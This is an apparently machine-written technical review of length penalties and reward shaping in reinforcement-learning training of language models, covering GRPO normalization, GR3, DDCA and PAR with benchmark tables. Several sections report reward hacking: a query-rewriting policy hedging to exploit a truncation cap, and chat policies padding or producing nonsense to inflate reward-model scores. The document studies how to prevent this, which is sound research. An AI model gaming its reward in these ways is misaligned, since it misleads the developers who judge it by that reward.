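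The distilled model exceeded its training cap when the test allowed longer responses. After a final training stage capped at 2,000 tokens, it averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME 2024, where the limit was far higher. This suits developers who want the model to think longer about hard problems, but those who must guarantee a maximum length still need to enforce it when the model is in use.

### When the scorer can't see the cut

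Truncation penalizes overlong solutions in mathematics because a solution cut off before its answer gets 0 from the verifier. It doesn't penalize long search queries in the same way, because a query is still usable without its last words. This was a problem in *CoRe*, a video-search rewriter whose policy learned to list several things the user might have meant.

CoRe capped each rewrite at 30 tokens and stopped generation there. The model that scored the rewrites used only the first 30 tokens, as the live search system would. A rewrite cut off at the cap therefore earned the same reward as one that ended there on its own, rather than losing its reward.

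Below the cap, the policy gained from hedging. The reward was roughly the rewrite's relevance to videos that users had clicked, divided by its relevance to videos that they had ignored. Clicked videos tended to cover more possible meanings of a query, so listing several meanings raised the numerator more than the denominator. As the rewrites grew wordier, more of them hit the cap, where extra words did not lower the reward. The reward kept improving, so the developers noticed the problem only because they were also tracking average length and the share of rewrites that the cap cut off.

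They then multiplied the reward by the length factor described earlier and by a second factor for rewrites that the cap had cut off:

$$r=r_{\text{base}}\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05}\cdot 0.98^{\,c}$$

Here c is 1 if the cap cut the rewrite off and 0 if the policy ended it, so the second factor makes the reward depend on whether the rewrite was cut off. Both factors are very mild. A rewrite that the policy ends at 30 tokens keeps 99.1% of its reward, and one that the cap cuts off at 30 keeps 97.1%.

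Such small deductions can work because CoRe selects its training pairs by reward rank. For each query, it samples 30 rewrites, pairs the two highest-reward rewrites with the two lowest, and trains the policy to prefer the higher one in each pair. When many rewrites have nearly equal rewards, a 3% deduction is enough to drop a wordy one out of the top two, but a wordy rewrite that is clearly better than the rest stays there.

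The developers trained two versions on the same week of data, with and without the two factors:

| | Without the factors | With the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Share of rewrites cut off by the cap | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Total reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

Relevance rose even though the wordy rewrites had been exploiting the relevance score, which suggests that the hedging was a poor way to raise it. This result comes from one pair of training runs, and more than a third of the rewrites still hit the cap. CoRe retrains every week. A new version now replaces the old one only if three reward measures improve and four others, including average length and the share of rewrites cut off, stay within set bounds. Over five months, 16 of 20 versions passed, and three of the four others failed on the measures outside the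 reward.

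## How group-relative training changes the strength of a penalty

Under GRPO, a length penalty capped at 0.01 can have far more than a hundredth of the influence of a right answer worth 1, because the policy trains on group-relative advantages instead of raw rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales whatever differences the group contains, however small.

### How the coefficient cancels

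Suppose a policy gives four correct answers to a prompt, with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and each earns $1-cL$, where c is the penalty per token. The mean reward is 1 − 2,500c and the standard deviation is about 1,118c. The shortest answer's advantage is then

$$\frac{(1-1000c)-(1-2500c)}{1118c}=\frac{1500c}{1118c}\approx 1.34$$

The four advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and none of them depends on c. With c = 0.0001, the penalty lowers the longest answer's reward by 0.4. With c = 0.0000001, it lowers the reward by only 0.0004, but the answer's advantage is still −1.34. A wrong answer in a group of two right and two wrong has an advantage of −1, so even with the smaller penalty, GRPO discourages the longest correct answer more strongly than it discourages a wrong answer in that mixed group.

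A hard cap or saturating curve shrinks the differences between rewards, but dividing by the group's standard deviation expands them again. With the earlier hyperbolic penalty, correct answers of 8,000 and 8,100 tokens differ in reward by about 0.0003, yet if they are the only two rollouts in the group, their advantages are +1 and −1. The division has no effect only where the penalties are exactly equal, as they are below the start of a ramp. Some trainers put a small floor under the standard deviation, but this helps only if the spread of penalties is about as small as the floor.

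Arora and Zanette work out a more general case in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025). Their sigmoid penalty keeps the reward of every correct answer between 1 − α and 1. If all the answers in a group are correct and their rewards are spread evenly over that range, the standard deviation is α/√12. Dividing each reward's distance from the mean by this standard deviation gives the best possible reward an advantage of √3, about 1.73, for any α. When they trained with this normalization, length and accuracy both fell sharply. They concluded that outputs had shortened too fast for the model to adapt.

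The coefficient matters again once the group contains wrong answers. If the group has four wrong answers with a reward of 0 alongside the four correct ones, and c is 0.00001, the correct answers get advantages from 1.03 down to 0.97 and the wrong ones get −1. The advantage gap between the shortest and longest correct answers is 0.06, compared with 2.68 when all the answers were correct, so the same penalty is about 44 times as strong in the all-correct group.

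In principle this could correct itself, because if shortening leads to a wrong answer, the group becomes mixed and correctness dominates again. Arora and Zanette's run suggests this correction can be too weak or too late. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, a group of four failures gets the same ±1.34, and training favors short wrong answers, which can lead to collapse.

The same problem can occur with rewards that have nothing to do with length. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation can turn very small differences between rewards into advantages of around one, which amplifies noise when a reward model gives similar scores to every output. In its experiments with such a reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the outputs. The division made little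 difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

### Keeping the penalty at its intended strength

Discarding groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, as DAPO does, removes the cases in which the penalty coefficient cancels completely. With plain 0/1 rewards, an all-correct group contributes nothing to the update anyway, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. A length penalty makes the rewards within that group differ, so the filter has to check for equal correctness rather than equal rewards.

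Among the remaining groups, the divisor varies much less. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that, with eight rollouts and 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation ranges from 0.33 with one right answer to 0.5 with four, a factor of 1.51. A small length penalty therefore keeps roughly its intended strength in every mixed group. The drawback is that the discarded all-correct groups come from the problems where shortening is least likely to reduce accuracy.

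Normalizing over the batch, one of the changes in DLER's recipe, keeps those groups and their small rewards. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.5 and c is 0.00001, the four correct answers get advantages from +0.03 to −0.03. Doubling c doubles these advantages, as a designer would expect.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* partly tests the two kinds of scaling on a recommender system. It compared a 0/1 reward with one based on the share of people who had named an item. Under per-group scaling, an item named by one person in 40 could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. Training with the share-based reward diverged on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model when nothing controlled output length. With length control, it worked on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, where per-group scaling did better than batch scaling. Amplification is therefore a risk, but it doesn't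 always harm training.

A trainer can also leave out the division altogether, as Arora and Zanette did by using RLOO.

*SmartThinker* (2026) keeps GRPO's division but adjusts the coefficient for each group, so that no correct answer gets a negative advantage. If $r^{\text{len}}$ is a length reward that is zero or negative for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, its coefficient λ must satisfy

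$$0<\lambda\le\frac{p^{\text{err}}}{\operatorname{mean}(r^{\text{len}})-\min(r^{\text{len}})}$$

where $p^{\text{err}}$ is the share of wrong answers in the group. For the four correct answers plus four wrong ones, this allows a penalty of up to 0.00018 per token. With only one wrong answer, the limit is 0.0001. With none, it is zero, because advantages in a group always sum to zero and any difference in length makes some correct answer's advantage negative.

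### Penalties that compare answers with each other

The linear penalty in these examples depends only on the answer's own length. Designers have trained many reasoning models with penalties that compare each answer's length with the lengths of the others in its group, so that they don't have to guess how long an answer should be.

One early example comes from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in 2025. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give its formula in a comparison of length rewards. (This team is separate from the one whose truncation runs on MiMo-7B-RL collapsed.) The term depends on where an output falls between the shortest and the longest in its group:

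$$S=0.5-\frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

A correct answer's reward changes by λS, so it gains 0.5λ if it is the shortest output in the group and loses 0.5λ if it is the longest. A wrong answer's reward changes by λ times the smaller of S and 0, so a short wrong answer gains nothing and a long one loses reward.

This removes all information about scale. Correct answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens get the same terms as answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. The term is also sensitive to outliers. In a group of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 30,000 tokens, the first three answers get 0.50, 0.47 and 0.43, so the one very long answer nearly erases the differences between the others.

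When Li and colleagues tried this penalty, training collapsed. They attribute this to the lack of a gate that would switch the penalty off for wrong answers. If all four answers of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens are wrong, GRPO turns their length terms into advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The policy then learns to give shorter answers to problems it can't yet solve, which could cause the collapse. But Kimi k1.5 used a variant of mirror descent instead of GRPO, so the collapse doesn't show that the penalty failed in its original setting. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring relative length only among the correct answers and guaranteeing each of them a minimum reward.

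Arora and Zanette's sigmoid also applies only to correct answers, but its input is an answer's length in standard deviations from their mean length. With α = 0.2, the penalties for the four correct answers are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. Under RLOO, the shortest answer gets an advantage of about 0.08. For comparison, a correct answer in a group of two correct and two wrong answers would get 0.67 without a penalty. Halving α to 0.1 halves the shortest answer's advantage under RLOO, but under GRPO that advantage would be 1.32 with either α.

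They trained two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models on 3,200 math problems for only 100 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
| α = 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 tokens | 92.7%, 3,340 tokens | 53.7%, 11,725 tokens |
| α = 0.05 | 92.7%, 943 tokens | 92.3%, 3,259 tokens | 56.0%, 10,768 tokens |
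| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 tokens | 92.1%, 2,824 tokens | 51.3%, 10,893 tokens |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 tokens | 88.3%, 1,978 tokens | 53.3%, 9,209 tokens |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 tokens | 83.3%, 1,719 tokens | 51.3%, 9,832 tokens |

Without the division, α controls how much the outputs shorten, at least on the two easier tests. Training at α = 0.1 beat cutting off the original model's outputs at 8,000 tokens, which gave 88.6% on MATH500 with an average of 3,321 tokens. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by about ten points on both GSM8K and MATH500, although Arora and Zanette prove that their objective preserves accuracy. Their proof assumes that the policy can learn any distribution over answers and that every prompt has a correct answer, which removes any trade-off between accuracy and length.

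At α = 0.2, outputs were 82% shorter on GSM8K than with α = 0, but only 21% shorter on AIME. Arora and Zanette see this as the model adapting its effort to the difficulty of the problem. Li and colleagues call it *difficulty over-adaptation*. On easy problems, a confident policy writes answers of nearly equal length, so the standard deviation of the lengths is small and a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. On hard problems, lengths vary widely and long outputs are penalized relatively little. The accuracy figures give some support to Li and colleagues, since most of the accuracy loss at α = 0.2 and 0.4 was on the two easier tests.

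When rewards depend on comparing lengths within a group, halving the length of every answer doesn't change their relative positions, standardized lengths or rewards. A policy therefore can't raise its average reward by making all its answers shorter. Its answers keep getting shorter anyway, because the shorter answers in each group get higher rewards than the longer ones.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that when a rollout's reward depends on the rest of its group, subtracting the group mean changes what training optimizes. Training then favors rollouts that raise their own reward and also those that lower the rewards of the others, with a weight of 1/(K − 1) on the second effect in a group of K. Their experiments use rewards for diversity, where this kind of competition is harmful, and their alternative algorithm credits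 each rollout with its effect on the group's total reward.

The theorem has an odd implication for length penalties. If each rollout's penalty is proportional to its standardized length, the penalties in a group always sum to zero. Crediting each rollout with its effect on the total would therefore remove the pressure to shorten, while mean-centered GRPO strengthens it by a factor of K/(K − 1). Such a penalty works only because the rollouts compete. The average penalty stays at zero as outputs get shorter, so the average reward can't be used to track the change, and the pressure to shorten doesn't ease.

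### Wrong answers in the baseline

Even with a fixed penalty per token, the group changes how the penalty acts. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify two faults in the usual method, where a correct answer earns $1-\gamma L$ and a wrong one earns 0. If n of the G answers are correct and their average length is $\bar L_C$, a correct answer's advantage before any division is

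$$A_i=\left(1-\frac nG\right)-\gamma\left(L_i-\frac nG\,\bar L_C\right)$$

The first fault is called the *dilution of the length baseline*. The formula compares each correct answer's length with only a fraction of the average correct length. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with lengths of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and γ is 0.0001. Their average length is 3,000 tokens, but the formula compares them with 750 tokens. The shorter answer gets a penalty of 0.125 and the longer one 0.325, even though the shorter one is below average.

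The gap between the two correct answers is 0.2 with or without dilution, so dilution mainly weakens the advantage of being right. GRPO largely undoes this by dividing by the standard deviation, after which the correct answers average an advantage of 1.71, compared with 1.73 without a penalty. Dilution therefore matters more in algorithms such as RLOO that don't divide.

The other fault Peng and colleagues identify is a *mismatch between difficulty and penalty*, meaning that no single γ suits both hard and easy problems.

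Their remedy, DDCA, computes separate advantages for correctness and length:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{acc}}-\beta\,\frac nG\left(\sigma(z_i)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{other correct}}\,\sigma(z)\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary RLOO advantage for correctness. In the second, $\sigma(z_i)$ is the same sigmoid of standardized length that Arora and Zanette use, and β sets the penalty's overall strength. Wrong answers have no length term. Multiplying by n/G, the share of correct answers, makes the penalty weaker on hard problems, as it is in Apriel-Reasoner.

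They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems. The averages in the table cover GSM8K, MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. TLMRE is a non-linear penalty. Its name matches the initials of the title of Arora and Zanette's paper, but Peng and colleagues credit it to other researchers.

| Training | DeepSeek distilled, average | DeepScaleR, average | DeepScaleR, GSM8K | DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 |
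|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0%, 6,612 tokens | 72.5%, 4,522 tokens | 86.9%, 1,700 tokens | 31.1%, 8,301 tokens |
| RLOO, no penalty | 68.1%, 6,061 tokens | 72.5%, 4,182 tokens | 87.2%, 1,424 tokens | 30.8%, 7,994 tokens |
| GRPO, linear penalty | 64.6%, 4,747 tokens | 68.3%, 2,981 tokens | 77.2%, 224 tokens | 27.5%, 6,437 tokens |
| ThinkPrune, cap of 4,000 | 66.7%, 4,590 tokens | 72.1%, 3,824 tokens | 87.1%, 1,433 tokens | 30.8%, 7,044 tokens |
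| TLMRE | 66.8%, 6,205 tokens | 71.0%, 3,431 tokens | 86.4%, 785 tokens | 29.2%, 6,879 tokens |
| DDCA | 68.5%, 4,908 tokens | 72.2%, 3,095 tokens | 86.9%, 672 tokens | 29.8%, 6,109 tokens |

DDCA kept nearly all the accuracy of training without a penalty and used 19% to 26% fewer tokens. The linear penalty under GRPO did worst, and it lost the most accuracy on GSM8K, the easiest test. This loss would be expected if the coefficient cancels in all-correct groups, since easy problems produce the most of these groups. A mismatch between the penalty and problem difficulty should instead do most of its damage on hard problems.

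The ablations also only partly fit the theory. Without the n/G factor, the distilled model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. This supports weakening the penalty on hard problems, but the gap is little more than one problem out of 30. When Peng and colleagues kept the factor but included wrong answers when computing the length term, outputs on MATH500 averaged 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248, with about the same accuracy. They conclude that this dilution weakens the pressure to shorten, although they had argued earlier that it penalizes correct answers too much. Separating the correct answers seems to help, but the reason is unclear from this experiment.

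### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

Arora and Zanette's gate and Peng and colleagues' separate baseline both require each answer to be either right or wrong. A reward model gives graded scores, so there is no obvious point at which to switch the penalty on. GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), the method that Li and colleagues propose, multiplies the task reward R by a length factor:

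$$\hat R=R\cdot S,\qquad S=\frac{1}{1+a\,L/\bar L}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the mean length of all the outputs in the group and a sets the strength. For math and code they used a = 0.33:

| Length relative to the group's mean | Factor |
|---|---|
| Half | 0.86 |
| Equal | 0.75 |
| Twice | 0.60 |
| Four times | 0.43 |

This is the hyperbolic shape from the earlier table, with the reward as its ceiling. At any length, a correct answer keeps some positive reward and a wrong answer earns 0.

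With 0/1 rewards, multiplying the reward by S gives exactly the same result as an additive penalty that applies only to correct answers. The two methods differ when rewards are graded. Suppose a nearly empty reply has a quality of 0.1 and an S of about 1.00, while a reply of average length has a quality of 0.3 and an S of about 0.75. Adding S to quality gives about 1.10 for the nearly empty reply and 1.05 for the better one, so training favors writing almost nothing. Multiplying gives about 0.10 and 0.23, so the better reply gets the higher reward.

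Li and colleagues state the difference as two propositions about the group-relative advantage. With additive shaping, where the reward is R + λS, the advantage is

$$A^{(+)}=\frac{R-\bar R+\lambda\,(S-\bar S)}{\operatorname{std}(R+\lambda S)}$$

where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the group's means. Length enters the numerator with the fixed weight λ, whether the output is good or bad. With multiplicative shaping, the advantage is

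$$A^{(\times)}=\frac{R\,(S-\bar S)+\bar S\,(R-\bar R)-\operatorname{cov}(R,S)}{\operatorname{std}(RS)}$$

Here cov(R, S) is the covariance of R and S within the group. Each output's reward R now weights its deviation in length, so length matters little for poor outputs and fully for the best ones.

The cancellation occurs with both formulas, since both reduce to $(S-\bar S)/\operatorname{std}(S)$ if every output has R = 1. Under GR3 with a = 0.33, the four correct answers get +1.43, +0.35, −0.53 and −1.25. A much smaller value of a would bring these close to the linear penalty's ±1.34 and ±0.45. GR3 therefore also discards groups in which every output earns the maximum reward.

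The reason that Li and colleagues give for discarding them is slightly different. They choose a so that a top-scoring answer of average length wouldn't get a negative advantage:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+a}\ge\mu_{\hat R}$$

where $\mu_{\hat R}$ is the group's mean reward after rescaling. Because the curve is convex, the average of the factors is higher than the factor at the average length unless all the lengths are equal. In the example, the average factor is 0.761 and the factor at the average length is 0.752, so an all-correct group fails the condition for any positive a.

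In mixed groups the condition limits a. Suppose seven answers are correct with 1,000 tokens each and one is wrong with 9,000, so the mean length is 2,000. With a = 0.33, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens would earn 0.752, just above the group's mean reward of 0.751. With a = 1 it would earn 0.50 against a mean of 0.58, and training would make such answers less likely. To calibrate a, Li and colleagues train briefly, measure how often groups satisfy the condition at various values of a, and pick the largest value that satisfies it consistently, for example in at least 99.9% of cases.

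They keep the advantage positive only for the average correct answer because they consider it impossible to do so for every correct answer when most of the group is correct, however small a is. That is strictly true only when the whole group is correct. If 15 of 16 answers are correct and most are near the average length, even a correct answer twice that length keeps a positive advantage for any a below about 0.07, though an a that small would shorten outputs much less. SmartThinker's bound gives a similar result for additive penalties.

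A sweep on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model shows that a does control the strength once the uniform groups are gone:

| a | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.0%, 16,531 tokens | 83.9%, 5,399 tokens |
| 1.0 | 34.9%, 6,316 tokens | 83.0%, 848 tokens |
| 0.5 | 40.5%, 7,923 tokens | 87.1%, 1,705 tokens |
| 0.33 | 45.2%, 8,381 tokens | 89.3%, 2,214 tokens |
| 0.2 | 45.1%, 10,174 tokens | 88.9%, 2,838 tokens |
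| 0.1 | 43.2%, 10,759 tokens | 88.2%, 3,419 tokens |

Below 0.33, outputs grew longer without becoming more accurate, so the calibration rule picked a good value here.

### GR3 against other penalties

Li and colleagues also compared GR3 with truncation and with Arora and Zanette's sigmoid after 800 training steps. They ran all of these comparisons themselves.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
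| GRPO, no penalty | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 tokens |
| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 tokens | 86.5%, 1,438 tokens |
| Truncation at 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 tokens | 87.6%, 2,918 tokens |
| Sigmoid, α = 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 tokens | 76.0%, 1,349 tokens |
| Sigmoid, α = 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 tokens | 60.5%, 1,265 tokens |
| GR3 | 44.0%, 8,760 tokens | 88.7%, 2,405 tokens |

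The sigmoid appears to do very badly on MATH500, but Li and colleagues say that all their experiments use the standard GRPO advantage, which includes the division by the group's standard deviation that Arora and Zanette had warned against. Arora and Zanette's own 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 82.9% with 2,350 tokens at α = 0.2, without that division and after an eighth as many steps. The comparison is therefore a poor test of their published method, but it is better evidence for the cancellation. Cutting α to a twentieth of its value left the MATH500 outputs almost as short, while accuracy did not fall at either setting on AIME, which has few problems that the model always solves.

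On the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, Li and colleagues compared GR3 with the released models from other projects:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 39.4%, 14,032 tokens | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens |
| GRPO, no penalty | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 44.7%, 12,540 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens |
| LASER-DE | 51.7%, 4,931 tokens | 36.7%, 5,048 tokens | 92.4%, 1,580 tokens |
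| DLER | 49.5%, 3,272 tokens | 35.6%, 3,288 tokens | 93.2%, 1,650 tokens |
| GR3 | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens | 46.9%, 8,582 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |

GR3 and DLER are close on MATH500. On the AIME tests, GR3 scores about 11 points higher but uses about two and a half times as many tokens, so neither is better on both accuracy and length. The released models also went through different training, so the gap can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Scores also vary between evaluations. DLER's developers reported 55.6% on AIME 2024 for their 7-billion-parameter model, six points more than Li and colleagues measured.

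The comparison with plain GRPO is better controlled, since the same team trained both models. GR3 was more accurate on all three tests and used 28% to 65% fewer tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter outputs concentrate the reward on the steps that matter, but they support this only with sample outputs.

They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. GR3 scored 41.6% on LiveCodeBench with 7,504 tokens, compared with 42.4% and 10,956 tokens for GRPO. On MultiPL-E, GR3 scored 70.9% with 2,127 tokens, compared with 71.1% and 4,794 tokens for GRPO. GR3 used 32% fewer tokens on the first benchmark and 56% fewer on the second, and its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower on each.

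The chat experiments test GR3 where padding is the main concern. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with a reward model and passed its scores through a sigmoid. Arena-Hard-Auto reports a judge's preferences without correcting for length, while the AlpacaEval figure is the length-controlled win rate.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.6, 1,139 tokens | 40.1, 737 tokens |
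| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 tokens | 33.9, 1,993 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9, 1,377 tokens | 44.1, 859 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 77.2, 1,171 tokens | 50.2, 778 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6, 2,343 tokens | 53.5, 1,670 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8, 1,178 tokens | 55.8, 765 tokens |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the answers. For the smaller model, it also lowered the length-controlled win rate below its starting point, so much of the apparent improvement was padding. GR3 matched or beat GRPO's scores with answers about as long as the original model's, even on the test that doesn't correct for length. Additive penalties that switched on above a quality threshold did worse than plain GRPO in the chat setting at every threshold tested, and made answers shorter than the original model's.

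For chat, Li and colleagues list a = 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than for math. At that value, an answer of average length keeps 99.87% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 99.73%. If the figure is right, the penalty could hardly have halved the length of the answers without the division by the group's standard deviation. When the quality scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.001 from length is negligible. If the scores bunch together near the top of the sigmoid until their standard deviation is also about 0.001, length counts as much as quality. That would fit the training run, in which answers grew longer while the reward was rising and became shorter once it had leveled off.

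## Making the reward itself level off

In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues passed the reward model's scores through a sigmoid before applying any length factor. The sigmoid alone can counter padding because it limits how much padding can raise the reward, whereas a length penalty has to increase by more than the padding adds to the score.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version of this Preference as Reward, or PAR. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model fitted to human preferences.) For each prompt, the trainer also samples M *reference answers* from the model as it was before this training, and the reward model scores them. If the policy's answer scores $r$ and the reference answers score $r_{\text{ref}}^1,\dots,r_{\text{ref}}^M$, the policy receives

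$$r_{\text{RL}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\!\left(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\right)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to the reference answer. PAR therefore trains the policy on its estimated win rate against its earlier self. With one reference answer, the reward behaves as follows:

| Score above the reference | PAR reward | Gain from one more point of score |
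|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0016 |

Suppose 500 tokens of filler raise the raw score by one point. At the start of training, when the policy's answers score about as well as the references, the filler adds 0.23 to the saturating reward. Once the answers score 4 points higher, it adds only 0.011. A linear length penalty of 0.0001 per token, which comes to 0.05 for the filler, would then remove the incentive to add it. If the reward were the raw score, the filler would still add a full point, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.002 per token.

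PAR includes no such penalty and doesn't measure length. The sigmoid always rises with the score, so if the reward model scores a padded answer above a plain one, the padded answer still earns more. Real improvements in quality also add less reward as the score rises. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, because it keeps growing as the policy moves away from its starting point, while the reward for moving further shrinks.

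### Why a bounded reward steadies training

Fu and colleagues base PAR on two design principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then converge gradually.

Their argument for the bound concerns PPO's second network, the *critic*. At each token t, it tries to predict the return

$$G_t=\sum_{l=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,l-t}\,r_l$$

where T is the last token. The reward $r_l$ at each token is a KL term, and the last token also receives the reward for the whole answer. Training minimizes the squared difference between the prediction and the return. When the reward model's scores spread over a wide range, the returns do too, and the critic makes larger errors. PPO computes its advantages from the critic's predictions, so these errors lead to erratic and overly large updates. In their training runs, the critic's loss was steadier with PAR than with the raw score.

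They also prove a bound on the variance of the return. If every $r_l$ lies between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). A quantity confined to a range of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so the variance of the return is at most

$$\frac14\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2}$$

The theorem omits the factor of a quarter, but even with that factor the bound is too loose to explain much. It is 250,000 at γ = 0.999 and infinite at γ = 1, the paper's setting for PPO. The proof also assumes that every token's reward lies between 0 and 1, although the sigmoid doesn't bound the KL terms. Calculating the variance of PAR's reward alone, without the KL terms, is more useful. That reward arrives only once, at the last token, so with γ = 1 its variance is at most 0.25, whereas raw scores that range over 10 points can have a variance of up to 25.

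According to a second theorem, the sigmoid gives the policy's updates the least variance among smooth curves rising from 0 to 1. The proof relies on minimizing the average of $f(z)^2$ for a normally distributed z, but σ(z) does not minimize it, since the flatter curve σ(z/2) has a lower average. The case for the sigmoid therefore rests on the experiments.

Those experiments do support making the reward rise quickly at first. Fu and colleagues tried the curve σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the score above the reference. Like PAR, it has a ceiling of 1, but its slope at z = 0 is nearly 700 times smaller, and it is steepest at z = 3. The policy learned slowly at first and later exploited the reward model. The ceiling did not prevent this, probably because the reward rose fastest at high scores, where the reward model was less reliable.

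Subtracting the reference score also matters. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can score every answer to one prompt near 8 and every answer to another near −2. A sigmoid of the raw score would already be almost flat for the first prompt when training began. A single reference answer worked about as well as ten, while using none did much worse.

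### The comparison on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 examples from a set of preference data called UltraFeedback. They compared PAR with several other ways to transform the score:

- **Mean and deviation:** subtract the running mean μ of the scores and divide by their running standard deviation s.
- **Running clip:** replace scores below μ − s or above μ + s with the nearer of those two limits.
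- **Min–max:** rescale the scores so that the running minimum becomes 0 and the running maximum becomes 1.
- **Log-sigmoid:** take $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{.85})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}^{.85}$ is the 85th percentile of the reference scores.

The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column uses each run's checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

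| Reward | Win rate after one epoch | Average length after one epoch | Win rate at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 50.0% |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 70.5% |
| Mean and deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 69.9% |
| Running clip | 0.0% | 3,096 | 70.6% |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 69.4% |

The lengths are probably in characters, although the paper allows for either characters or tokens.

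The policy trained on the raw score improved and then collapsed. Padding was only part of the problem. When asked to outline a slide presentation, the Gemma model produced impressive-sounding nonsense. A Llama3-8B model trained the same way on other data showed padding more clearly. When asked for salty things to put in oatmeal, it listed dozens of foods, many of them not salty, and then advised the user to sleep eight hours and take a journey.

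PAR prevented the collapse but didn't raise the peak score, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. At their best checkpoints, all the methods scored between 69% and 72%, and the raw score did slightly better than PAR. A developer who could measure quality reliably during training could stop at the best checkpoint without using PAR. In the abstract, Fu and colleagues also claim a lead of at least five percentage points over competing approaches on AlpacaEval 2.0, but the lead over min–max scaling is 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the correction for length.

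The model trained with PAR gave answers 40% shorter than the model trained on the raw score, but 34% longer than the starting model. Before any of these transformations, the pseudocode applies an ordinary length penalty, which subtracts 0.01 from the score for each token over 300. Every method had this penalty, so it can't explain the differences between them, but the experiment doesn't show how long PAR's answers would be without it.

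When training was extended to a second epoch, min–max scaling failed but PAR kept working. With Llama3-8B and a different preference dataset, however, PAR's win rate stayed above 60% for a long time and then declined.

### Fixed and moving ceilings

The running clip has an upper limit, but it did no better than the raw score. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped scores at a fixed value of 5, which reduced the exploitation. Lowering the cap helped further.

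They don't explain this difference directly, but the formulas suggest a reason. The running clip's limits depend on the policy's recent scores. If those average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 3. Once the policy averages 6 with the same standard deviation, the ceiling is 7. The clip reduces the advantage of unusually high scores, but it doesn't stop the average from rising. In these runs, exploitation appeared once the average score passed about 6, a level the running clip allowed the policy to reach.

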